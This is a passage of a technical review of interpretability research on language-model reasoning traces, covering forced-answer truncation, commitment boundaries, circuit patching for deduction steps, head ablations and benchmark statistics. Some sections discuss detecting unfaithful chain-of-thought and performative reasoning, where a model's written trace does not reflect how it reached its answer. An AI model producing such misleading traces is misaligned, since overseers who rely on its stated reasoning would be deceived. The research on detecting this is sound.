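| Task | Steps in chain | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 8 | step 6 (75%) | step 5 (63%) | step 6 (75%) |
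| Bracket matching | 12 | step 11 (92%) | step 11 (92%) | step 9 (75%) |
| Logical deduction | 16 | step 16 (100%) | step 16 (100%) | step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. In two cases the peak is the last step, so there are no later steps that could be idle.

The deletion also makes the scores hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score at step k may mean either that the model hardly uses that step or that the earlier steps were already enough for the answer. They suggest replacing the corrupted step and keeping the rest of the chain, which would distinguish these two explanations.

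### Forcing an answer after every sentence

In the main experiment of *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) truncate reasoning traces without corrupting them. They study three reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They cut each trace after its i-th sentence, close the reasoning section, add a phrase that prompts the model for its final answer and record pᵢ, the probability of the most likely next token. The model also completes its short answer, so that they can compare this answer with the one given after the whole trace.

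The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. Every trace has such a sentence by definition, so the size of its rise relative to the others matters. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On MATH-500, confidence after each sentence was usually close to its level either without any reasoning or after the full trace.

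Gemma reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Confidence stayed high from then on, even though the remaining reasoning still contained checks and expressions of doubt. Scalena and colleagues call this later reasoning *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

The researchers dropped traces where the model was right without any reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. Confidence therefore rises by at least 0.5 in every remaining trace, but the rise may be spread over several sentences.

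They also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by small random amounts. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95%. With 50% of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is uneven because the second condition leaves an intact solution before the altered text, while the first has nothing the model could use to correct the errors. A fairer test would alter the early part and keep the later part, to see whether the model's rechecking restores the answer. The model also doesn't ignore the later text, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

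Forcing an answer after every sentence takes too much compute for everyday use, so Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize the boundary from the model's activations and stop the reasoning there. On MATH-500, the median saving was 35% of the trace for gpt-oss-20b, 48% for Qwen and 55% for Gemma. The effect on accuracy, which they describe as negligible, was negligible only at the more cautious settings. With gpt-oss-20b, stopping at the classifier's first positive prediction saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the full accuracy. Waiting for five positive predictions in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of just 6%.

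### Steps whose effect comes later

All three studies measure direct effects, so they miss any effect an intervention would have had by changing the later text. Suppose a group of attention heads makes a model stop and recheck a sum. If a researcher ablates those heads while the model reads a finished trace, the recheck is already in the text and the answer stays the same. If the model were generating the trace freely with those heads ablated, it might never write the recheck.

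Zhang and colleagues describe a real error of this kind. While simplifying an expression whose answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, the 1.5B model wrote that the constant term C was 0, and so lost the −24. As it wrote this, one attention head attended strongly to an earlier remark that the r³ term was 0 and could be ignored. The model seems to have confused the two terms, although attention weights alone don't prove that the head caused the mistake. Ablating the head after the trace is complete would probably change little, because the text already contains "C is 0". The head's effect should instead be tested at the point where the model wrote those words.

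Forcing early answers also shows only when the answer becomes available, not which sentences made it available. Suppose a problem needs five calculations in a fixed order, and the answer appears only after the fifth. Forced answers after each of the first four would be wrong, and confidence would rise only at the fifth, so the first four would look unimportant even though the fifth depends on them. A sentence near the start that makes the model choose the right method would look unimportant for the same reason. In general, if a necessary step always comes late, every step before it scores close to zero.

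In the number test by Scalena and colleagues, for example, altering a fifth of the numbers before the boundary changed the answer in 39% of runs, even though most sentences in that part of the trace add little to the model's confidence.

Sentences after the boundary can also leave the answer unchanged because they check the work and find no error. Checking may still correct the answer in other traces, where the model did make a mistake. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless. They call the phrase that forces an answer "a soft intervention" because it makes the model commit when it might have kept deliberating. Experiments that resample the text after a changed sentence, described in a later section, can include a step's effect on what the model writes next.

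### Forced answers compared with free continuation

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, measured how much difference it makes to force an immediate answer. Three stronger models wrote traces, and four weaker ones read them. The researchers cut each trace into ten parts and gave the readers the first part, then the first two, and so on. The reader had to answer at once in one condition and could continue the reasoning first in the other.

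On AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the two conditions gave opposite results. When the writer was right and the reader also got the answer at some point, 94.5% of the first correct forced answers came after the trace had stated the right number. With free continuation, 88% of the first correct answers came before the trace stated it. A researcher using only forced answers would conclude that most of the trace contributed nothing until the answer appeared.

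Without the trace, the readers' accuracy on these problems ranged from 16% to 46%, so Cheng and colleagues looked separately at 494 cases in which the reader failed without the trace but succeeded with a part that didn't yet contain the answer. In 48% of these cases, that part supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a way of splitting the problem into cases. In 47%, it supplied concrete partial results. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked. Because the readers were different models from the writers, the experiment shows that early text contains usable reasoning but doesn't show that the writer relied on it.

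The gap depends on the kind of answer. On MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, 64% of the first correct forced answers came before the trace had stated the answer, because readers could often use their own knowledge or guess. On logic puzzles, whose answers have many parts, an average of 83% of the parts had appeared when forced readers first succeeded, compared with 38% for readers who could continue. The objection to forced answers is therefore strongest for long calculations with one short result.

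The same study shows that a test on a complete trace can be easy to pass. Given whole AIME traces, the readers came within 0.2 percentage points of the writers' accuracy on average, although the weakest reader solved only 16% of the problems alone. In the forced condition, the readers' accuracy curves were almost identical. A circuit with very little mathematical ability could therefore match the full model's answers on complete traces, as circuit A in the earlier table nearly did.

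### Following the last stated answer

A model reading a trace may even follow a stated answer that contradicts the reasoning before it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this with worked solutions to GSM8K problems, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted the first, middle or final third of each solution and asked a model for the answer. Qwen 2.5 3B was right 97% of the time with intact solutions. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, while corrupting the final third cut it to 21%.

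The first test mostly detected where the solution stated its answer, so it doesn't show that the answer depends only on the last reasoning steps. Corrupting the final third lowered performance by 76 percentage points in that test, but by only 4 when Garcia removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning.

A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition. Qwen 2.5 3B had these accuracies:

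| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the reasoning but keeping the correct answer line lowered performance by 5 points, whereas making only the answer line wrong lowered it by 60. The effect of a wrong answer also depended on its position. Qwen 2.5 7B followed it in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the solution, but in only 2% when it came in a header before the question.

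The tendency to follow a wrong last line varies between models and mostly weakens with size. When the reasoning shown was correct but the last line was wrong, the 7B distilled R1 model followed the wrong answer in 98% of cases, Qwen3-14B in 48%, Microsoft's 14B Phi-4 in 30% and Qwen 2.5 32B in 1%. The tendency also appears when a model reads a finished solution rather than when it writes one. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5 3B partway through its own solutions and asked for an answer, accuracy was 2% after the first step, 27% after the third and 56% at the end, so the model does not settle on its answer at the start and then write a justification.

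Garcia reran an older corruption test but none of the three studies above, so we have to infer from their designs what the result means for them. It applies directly to the patching result in distilled R1 models, because the patched token is the stated answer itself and one of the models is the same 7B model that followed a wrong last line in 98% of Garcia's cases. The patching result is still evidence that an answer passes from the trace to the output, but not that the preceding reasoning influences the output. To show that, a researcher would have to patch an intermediate result in a trace that doesn't yet state the answer.

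The reasoning horizon is more doubtful. Ye and colleagues cut each chain at the corrupted step, so the error is always the last thing the model reads. In arithmetic, a late step often calculates the final answer or a number close to it. A model that simply repeats the last number would therefore lose the most confidence when the error comes late, producing a late peak regardless of how it used the earlier steps. The three models have between 6.7 and 9 billion parameters, within the range where Garcia found strong effects. Repeating the last number would not explain Gemma's negative scores on logical deduction.

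The commitment boundary is less exposed because it was measured on larger models, though one of them is Qwen3-14B, for which Garcia reports 48%. The AIME results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that the boundary may often be the sentence where the trace first states its answer. A researcher could check this by counting how often the two coincide, or by deleting stated answers from the trace before forcing a new one. The token savings hold either way, since it is reasonable to stop once the trace has stated the right answer. But if the boundary only marks the first statement of the answer, it can't show that the model had finished reasoning by then.

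## Finding a separate circuit for each reasoning step

A derivation contains many smaller choices before the final answer, such as which rule to apply next, and a single token often settles each one. Researchers can score that token by holding the text before it fixed, patching activations and reading the prediction, as in the names task. Doing this for every kind of step gives a set of small circuits that might together explain the whole trace.

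### Circuits for choosing premises and rules

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, applied this strategy to deduction problems. Each problem lists facts ("Q is true") and rules ("If Q then P"), and asks whether some letter is true. The prompt also contains worked examples in a fixed notation, which the model imitates. A typical step looks like this:

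F(KB['Q'], Rule10) => 'P'

Here the model takes Q from its list of known facts (KB, for knowledge base), applies rule 10 and derives P. It then writes the list again with P added and starts the next step.

The researchers sorted the tokens of such traces into six types and checked how confidently four models predicted them: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. Most tokens had high probabilities. The majority of those below 0.8 belonged to three types, and the researchers looked for a circuit for each:

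- the premise (here Q);
- the token after it, which either closes the list of premises or continues it;
- the rule number.

The rigid notation makes it easy to produce the aligned pairs of prompts that patching needs. For the choice of premise, the corrupted prompt replaces a fact that the trace uses, making K true instead of Q, so the correct token changes from Q to K. For the end of the premise list, the clean prompt has a rule that derives N from V alone, so the bracket should close after V. In the corrupted prompt, the only rule that gives N needs both V and B, so a comma should follow V. For the choice of rule, the corrupted prompt changes a rule's condition so that the rule no longer applies. A fourth kind of pair changes the worked examples so that they search the rules depth-first instead of breadth-first.

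A head's score is its *average indirect effect*. To compute it, the researchers copy the head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, measure how much the probability of the clean run's token rises, and average this over all pairs. If patching a head raised that probability from 5% to 35% on one pair, the head would score 0.30 on that pair. Patching at the words that differ between the prompts identifies heads that read the relevant fact or rule, while patching at the token just before the choice identifies heads that determine the choice.

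In all four models, the reading heads were in earlier layers than the choosing heads. Choosing a rule was the most concentrated step, with one head in Llama scoring above 0.30 and the best heads in the Qwen models above 0.12. Nguyen and colleagues then used path patching to find which heads pass information to which others. The resulting circuits overlap; in Llama, for instance, the same three heads in layers 10 and 11 read facts, rules and rule conditions.

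### What happens without those heads

To validate the circuits, the researchers set the top five heads for each role (eight in Phi-4) to zero and let the models write their own traces. These made up about 1% of all heads for one kind of choice and 3% for all three. On the synthetic problems, the share of correct steps without ablation was about 65% for Qwen3-8B and 50% for Llama. Removing the heads for just one kind of choice lowered this share more than removing three times as many random heads, and removing all three sets brought it close to zero in every model.

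Results on two established benchmarks show why it helps to score the reasoning steps as well as the answers. With all three sets removed, Phi-4 still answered 44.6% of the questions correctly on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these scores mainly to guessing after an incorrect chain. The models kept the format of the reasoning but no longer reasoned correctly, and a reader who saw only the final-answer accuracy could mistake this for partial success.

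This experiment resembles the later "completeness" test, which ablates the circuit and checks that the behaviour disappears. It does not test faithfulness, because the researchers never removed the other heads while keeping the circuit intact. They also left all the MLP blocks intact and did not ablate the heads they had located for the order of exploration.

It also doesn't show that each set of heads serves only its own step. The researchers zeroed the rule-selection heads at every token, so the damage could have occurred while the model was choosing a premise or copying the list of facts. Zeroing them only at the point just before a rule number would be more informative. The heads also matter outside deduction. On MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, removing one set did no more damage than removing random heads, but removing all three did substantially more. The paper's introduction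 calls the loss on MMLU slight, which understates this result.

Random heads are a weak control because many of them may do little on any task. A stronger control would be heads that matter equally for an unrelated task. Li and Subramani's comparison of circuits across tasks suggests that ablating those heads could do nearly as much damage as ablating the circuit's own heads.

### Moving activations from a worked solution to the answer

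Free-form text has no notation to mark the steps. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small non-reasoning model, on 32 arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset. In the clean run, a worked example prompts the model to write out its reasoning. In the corrupted run, the example gives only an answer, and so does the model. The two texts differ in length, but both lead up to the phrase "The answer is".

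The researchers take one attention head's output at one token of the written reasoning and copy it into the other run, at the position where the model is about to give its answer. They repeat this for every token, layer and head. This avoids having to line up the two texts, but it puts the head's output at a position where it would not normally appear. A large effect shows that the output contains information useful for the answer, but that information may not be what the head contributed when the model wrote that step.

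They use two measures. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares the next-token distribution of the patched run, P, with that of the clean run, Q. If R is the average of the two distributions, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R)

The first measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The second measure, the *margin recovery ratio* (MRR), has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' normalized logit difference, but compares the correct answer token with the highest-logit token among the others. Both measures cover only the answer's first token, which is a single digit in Qwen models.

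Patching one head at a time had little effect, so Dura and colleagues grouped the tokens by part of speech, chose the three best heads for each group (nouns, numbers, verbs and so on), and patched all the chosen heads at once. This lowered the average JSD from 0.387 to 0.242. With random activations, it was 0.402. Activations from a different problem's solution also lowered the JSD, but by less, so part of the effect doesn't depend on the particular numbers or names.

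Parts of speech are a rough substitute for reasoning steps. For example, a number copied from the question falls into the same group as a number the model has just calculated. The researchers acknowledge that another grouping might rank the heads differently. They also chose a new set of heads for each problem, with about 12 heads on average. Together, the JSD-based sets contain 94 different heads, more than a quarter of the model's 336, so the experiment did not find one circuit that serves all 32 problems.

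### Necessary heads that are not specific to reasoning

Dura and colleagues then zeroed the selected heads while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. Accuracy fell from 65.63% to 0%, and to 37.5% when they zeroed the same number of random heads instead. They repeated the test with prompts for a direct answer and with bare equations such as "28.0 - 15.0 =". The table gives the number of correct answers out of 32.

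| Heads set to zero | With written reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected by JSD | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Selected by MRR | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Selected by JSD, using random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

Each problem accounts for about three percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. On bare equations, however, removing the selected heads clearly matters, while removing random heads does not. Without the selected heads, the model continued "28.0 - 15.0 =" with 28.0, repeating the first number instead of subtracting. The heads are necessary for this model's written reasoning but not specific to it, so Dura and colleagues describe them as supporting several overlapping functions.

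The researchers chose the heads in the fourth row by patching in random activations and keeping the heads that reacted most favourably. These heads carried no information from a worked solution, yet zeroing them left only 4 correct answers. Dura and colleagues note that this procedure may select heads sensitive to any disturbance, and some heads in the main set could be too. Zeroing is also harsh, as Wang and colleagues argued for the names task, and substituting average activations might do less damage.

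Some failures arose while the model was writing the trace. In a problem about tiling a floor, the ablated model repeated "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" and never reached an answer. In another, it brought in the six friends from the worked example. The researchers had selected the heads for their effect at the answer position but zeroed them throughout the trace, so the drop to zero combines the heads' direct effect on the answer with their effect through the text of the trace. Giving the ablated model an intact trace and having it produce only the answer would separate the two.

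### Selecting a few tokens from each sentence

Sequential patching also takes a lot of compute. Testing every head at a single token took about 30 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, an 8,000-token trace would take 66 hours, even though the model has only half a billion parameters.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduce the computation needed by analysing only a few tokens in each sentence. They want to detect traces that misrepresent the model's reasons, so "unfaithful" in their title refers to the trace, not to a circuit. They use graphs of how features inside a replacement model of Llama 3.1 8B contribute to a prediction. A graph for the whole trace would require too much computation, and its token-level detail would be hard to match to the written steps.

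They select tokens in two stages. First, they discard the tokens the model was most certain about, which are those where its next-token distribution had the lowest entropy. They then replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. A "so" or "then" that the model was uncertain about might pass the first stage but score low in the second, because replacing it changes little. The sentence's graph starts at the last selected token and includes only features at the selected positions.

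An earlier method that traced every token ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, using a processor with 80 GB. The selective version used 48–55% less memory and traced 62–69% fewer tokens. Detection accuracy using the graphs also depended on how tokens were chosen, averaging 75.5% with both stages, 69% with the replacement test alone and 65.5% with entropy alone. The lower accuracy with entropy alone gives some reason for caution about Nguyen and colleagues' decision to look for circuits only where the models were uncertain, though their goal was different.

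Shen and colleagues link the sentence graphs into a sequence, but the links represent only the order of the sentences and the similarity of their representations, not whether one sentence's circuit affects the next. A trained classifier can also distinguish honest traces from misleading ones using graphs that leave out most of the mechanism, as long as what remains differs between the two. The detection scores therefore can't show that the graphs reproduce the model's behaviour.

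### Whether step circuits add up to a whole trace

None of these three papers runs its step circuits without the rest of the model, either one at a time or together. Nguyen and colleagues measured the damage from removing heads, Dura and colleagues also measured the effect of moving activations between runs, and Shen and colleagues measured agreement with human labels. We therefore don't know whether any of these circuits could produce even one step on its own. Even if each could, there are reasons to doubt that they would work together.

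First, the circuits would have to generate every token in the trace. Nguyen and colleagues have circuits for three of their six token types. The other types include the copied list of facts and the newly derived fact. The full model usually predicts these tokens with confidence, but a circuit may not, because it may lack the mechanism the full model uses. One missing fact in the list can spoil every later step.

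A subtler problem is that the steps of a trace are connected through activations as well as text, because attention heads read activations from earlier positions. Suppose the model already computes that rule 10 applies while writing the premise Q, and a later head reads this result when the model chooses the rule. The circuit for the premise could omit that computation and still score perfectly on the premise. The circuit for the rule could also score perfectly, because its test takes the earlier activations from the full model. The two circuits would fail when joined, even though the text up to that point was correct.

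Researchers could join the circuits for separate steps by keeping all of them active at every token, but a head from one circuit may then interfere with a step whose circuit was tested without it. Alternatively, they could switch circuits from token to token. A short program could do this for Nguyen and colleagues' notation, because the punctuation shows what kind of token comes next. But in ordinary prose, choosing the next kind of step is part of the reasoning, so the switching would need its own circuit.

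Work outside long traces offers partial precedents. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) merges the circuits of arithmetic subtasks into a *union circuit* and conjectures that it can stand in for the circuit of the combined task. It examines this by measuring how much the two circuits overlap and by using the union circuit to guide further training, neither of which tests whether the union circuit can perform the combined task alone. *CircuitTree* (2026) goes further and builds a syllable classifier out of single-phoneme circuits taken from a speech model. This shows that separately found circuits can be usefully combined, but a syllable has only a few parts, and the classifier does not have to continue from a long text it has already generated.

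Researchers could probably test the joined circuits directly on the deduction problems. They would replace the activation of every head outside these circuits with its average, let the model write the whole proof, and compare it with the full model's proof. Suppose a proof has ten steps with three choices each, and each circuit alone matches the full model's choice 98% of the time. If the errors were independent, the joined circuits would match all thirty choices in 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of proofs. A much lower figure would suggest that joining the circuits causes errors that the separate tests missed. The researchers should also compare final answers, because a proof that uses the rules in another order can reach the same conclusion.

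### Traces that backtrack

Deduction in this notation is unusually easy to divide into steps. The model restates all the information it has at every step and makes each choice in one or two tokens. It never withdraws a fact, even in the depth-first examples, which only change the order in which it uses the rules. Simple calculations with a fixed sequence of operations should also divide well if researchers label the operations instead of the parts of speech.

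Reasoning models often write traces that lack these properties. Suppose a model calculates that a room has an area of 14 square feet, continues for several sentences, and then writes "Wait, I added instead of multiplying." Researchers could still look for a circuit that predicts the word "Wait" by pairing this trace with one where the area is correct. But after that word the two texts no longer line up, because one returns to the calculation and the other continues.

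After the correction, the model must ignore the earlier figure of 14, which is still in the trace. If researchers found a circuit for using an earlier result on traces without mistakes, they would not have tested it on this problem. The circuit might copy the most recent area correctly in every test and still copy the wrong one here. The division into steps is also uncertain, because a calculation may look like part of the solution until the model abandons it.

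Selecting tokens sentence by sentence doesn't solve this. Shen and colleagues' replacement test covers only the rest of the sentence and the predictions immediately after it, so it could give a low score to a token whose main effect is a correction fifty sentences later. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to free-form reasoning. None of the three papers tests a long trace in which a reasoning model revises its own work.

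## Attention heads tested by the score on finished answers

Researchers can disable some attention heads, let the model write its whole trace, and check the final answer, which avoids dividing the trace into steps. The score then reflects both the heads' direct and through-text effects. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) uses this approach to study what changes inside a model when further training turns it into a reasoning model. It compares Alibaba's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models with DeepSeek's distilled R1 models of the same sizes.

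### Heads found in the opening words

Park and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to find each model's circuit. Each prompt contained a problem and the first few words of a response. For the reasoning model, the clean prompt ended with one of its typical openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted prompt ended with an opening from the ordinary model, such as "To determine the". For the ordinary model, they swapped the two. They scored edges by the KL divergence between next-token predictions at a single position and kept the top 5,000.

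They called a head *emergent* if it was in the reasoning model's circuit but not in the ordinary model's. About two-thirds of the ordinary model's heads and all of its MLP blocks stayed in the circuit after distillation, and many new heads appeared. An emergent head doesn't necessarily have a new function, because its edges may have ranked just below the cutoff before training and just above it afterwards. Repeating the search can also return different edges, as it did on Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task.

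The researchers then zeroed roughly 5 to 10 of these heads and ran whole benchmarks, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and allowing up to 32,000 tokens of context.

The search therefore scores one prediction a few words into the response, while the test scores an answer that may come thousands of tokens later. A head that makes the model start with "Okay, so" could rank highly in the search without affecting the mathematics. The circuit could also omit a head that detects arithmetic errors and is essential to the answer, because the opening words contain no arithmetic. If removing the circuit's heads leaves the benchmark score unchanged, the circuit may still explain the opening words correctly.

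### What happened to the scores

The benchmarks were two years of AIME, the easier AMC competition and the science questions in GPQA. As controls, the researchers also removed heads found only in the ordinary model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last column gives the total number solved, calculated from the percentages using 30 problems for each AIME, 198 for GPQA and 83 for AMC.

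| Model | Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC | Solved, of 341 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 | 109 |
| 1.5B | Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 | 96 |
| 1.5B | Ordinary model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 | 84 |
| 1.5B | Trivia heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 | 163 |
| 7B | Reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 | 166 |
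| 7B | Ordinary model's heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 | 172 |
| 7B | Trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 | 164 |

Park and colleagues write that removing the reasoning heads consistently lowers performance. This is true of the 1.5B model, which solved 13 fewer problems in total without them, but it solved 25 fewer without the ordinary model's heads. In the 7B model, removing the reasoning heads raised three of the four scores. Park and colleagues suggest that some emergent heads are unimportant or even confuse the model. However, the AIME 2024 score rose by at least 10 points whichever heads they removed, including the trivia heads, so the intact model's 40% may have come from an unlucky run.

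Removing the trivia heads is the most informative control. Without them, the 1.5B model solved nothing, which suggests general damage to its ability to write a usable response. A collapse to zero is therefore weak evidence that a set of heads is specific to reasoning. The same caution applies to the experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions and then removed about 10 of the heads that emerged. Every score fell sharply, often to near zero, but removing the trivia heads had a similar effect on a model of the same size.

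### How small an effect these benchmarks can detect

On 30 problems, 30.0% is nine correct answers and 26.6% is eight. The drop in the 1.5B model's AIME 2024 score is a single problem. If a model solves a share p of n independently chosen problems, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.3 and n = 30, the standard error of a score is 8.4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 12 points, so a drop of 3.3 points is almost no evidence of a real change. The 1.5B model's 10-point drop on AIME 2025 and the 7B model's 13-point rise on AIME 2024 are also weak evidence, since each is about one standard error.

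The scores in the table appear to come from a single run, although Park and colleagues state that they average several responses to each problem, which would reduce this error. Every AIME score is a whole number of problems out of 30, and the GPQA and AMC scores also fit whole numbers of problems. Averages over several responses would usually fall between these values.

The size of experiment needed depends on the effect the researchers want to detect. By convention, they might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. The number of independent rollouts per condition is then about

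n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a 5-point change near 50%, the bracketed term is about 0.5, so n is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 rollouts per condition. With 30 rollouts per condition, the smallest change detectable with the same reliability is about 36 points. A single AIME run can therefore show that a model's score has collapsed, but it can't rank heads when removing each one lowers the score by only a few points.

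The same problem affects an experiment on Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The researchers found no heads exclusive to the mode with a trace, so they zeroed some that were exclusive to the mode without one. In that mode, the score rose from 30.0% to 36.6% on AIME 2024 and from 13.3% to 20.0% on AIME 2025, but fell from 67.4% to 61.4% on AMC. They suggest that removing redundant heads may make the model's reasoning clearer. Each AIME gain is two problems, and none of the changes on the five benchmarks exceeds one standard error. When they drew up to 64 responses per AIME 2024 problem, the intact model was slightly more likely than the altered one to solve a problem at least once as the number of attempts grew. The altered model did better only on a measure of efficiency at one or two attempts.

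### Variation between problems and between rollouts

A benchmark score varies for two reasons. Some problems are harder than others, so another set of 30 would give another average. The model may also solve a given problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Let pᵢ be its chance of solving problem i. With N problems and K rollouts of each, the variance of the average score is

B/N + W/(N × K)

where B is the variance of pᵢ between problems, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance between rollouts of one problem. More rollouts reduce only the second term.

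As an invented example, suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and a 10% chance of solving each problem in the other half. Then B, the variance between problems, is 0.16, and W, the variance between rollouts of the same problem, is 0.09. With one rollout on each of 30 problems, the standard error is 9.1 points when estimating accuracy on problems of this kind. With 64 rollouts on each, it is still 7.3 points, because there are only 30 problems. When estimating accuracy on these particular 30 problems, the same increase in rollouts reduces the standard error from 5.5 points to 0.7.

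An ablation experiment compares two conditions, so it can use *pairing*. The researcher gives both versions of the model the same problems, subtracts one success rate from the other for each problem, and averages the differences. A hard problem lowers both rates, so its difficulty cancels out. In the example, with one rollout per problem, the standard error is 7.7 points if both versions get the same problems and 12.9 points if they get different ones. Pairing reduces the number of rollouts needed to detect a 5-point effect from about 1,570 per condition to about 560, or 19 on each of the 30 problems.

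The saving from pairing depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty. If the model had a 50% chance on every problem, all the variation would be between rollouts and pairing would save nothing. The saving also depends on the ablation having a similar effect on each problem. If the ablation greatly lowers accuracy on geometry but not on algebra, 30 problems may give a poor estimate of its effect on a new set, however many rollouts the researcher runs.

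Park and colleagues ran all conditions on the same problems but report only totals, so readers can't tell how many problems changed in each direction. The 7B model's net gain of four problems on AIME 2024 could be four gained and none lost, or ten gained and six lost. Four gained and none lost would be the strongest evidence, but even that would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the ablation had no effect, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way, and four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight.

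Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, show that a paired design can detect a small difference in accuracy when traces are truncated at different steps. They looked for steps where the internal probability of the right answer had stopped changing although the trace continued. They cut each trace at such a step, cut the same trace one or two steps away as a control, and asked for an answer each time. Over 2,088 traces, accuracy was 2.8 points higher at the selected step, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 4.7. If each cut had used a separate set of 2,088 traces, with accuracies near 50%, the margin of error would have been about 3 points either way, and the interval around the same difference would have included zero.

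### Patching before the trace begins

Researchers can also combine activation patching with a score on the finished response. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) patched Qwen3 models only while they processed the prompt, then let them generate the whole response. The prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests whose instructions a program can check, such as using no commas or writing at least 300 words.

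Turning the reasoning trace on lowered the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on model size. But 10–20% of prompts changed between pass and fail. Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions by how the trace affected them. With a trace, models did better on a *Planning* group, which mostly requires counting or organizing across the whole response, and worse on a *Precision* group, where one stray character can break the rule.

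For each instruction that passed in one mode and failed in the other, the experiment had these steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt in the mode that passed and save the activations.
2. Run it in the mode that failed, replacing the output of one layer's attention or MLP block at every prompt position the two runs share.
3. Let the model write up to 4,096 tokens without further changes.
4. Check whether the response now meets the instruction.

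Planning failures occurred in the mode without a reasoning trace, so their patches came from the mode with one. For precision failures, the patching went in the opposite direction. The table gives the restoration rate (the share of failures repaired, averaged over all layers) for both kinds of patch.

| Model size | Planning, attention | Planning, MLP | Precision, attention | Precision, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
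| 1.7B | 23.4% | 23.4% | 31.4% | 31.9% |
| 4B | 40.0% | 40.0% | 58.3% | 58.6% |
| 8B | 18.9% | 20.1% | 37.4% | 37.9% |
| 14B | 14.1% | 13.6% | 43.5% | 43.4% |

Senthil Kumar concludes that the information needed for Precision instructions is more often recoverable from the model's processing of the prompt, while Planning may depend more on computation during the trace. The samples are small, with 59 Planning failures and 156 Precision failures across all four models.

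A more basic problem is that the patches may have changed almost nothing. The prompts for the two modes are identical, except that the one for the mode without a trace has an empty reasoning section added at the end. In these models, the activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The two runs should therefore have the same activations at every shared position, apart from rounding, and the patch would replace them with nearly exact copies. The repaired responses could then come from tiny numerical differences that change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, after which the texts diverge.

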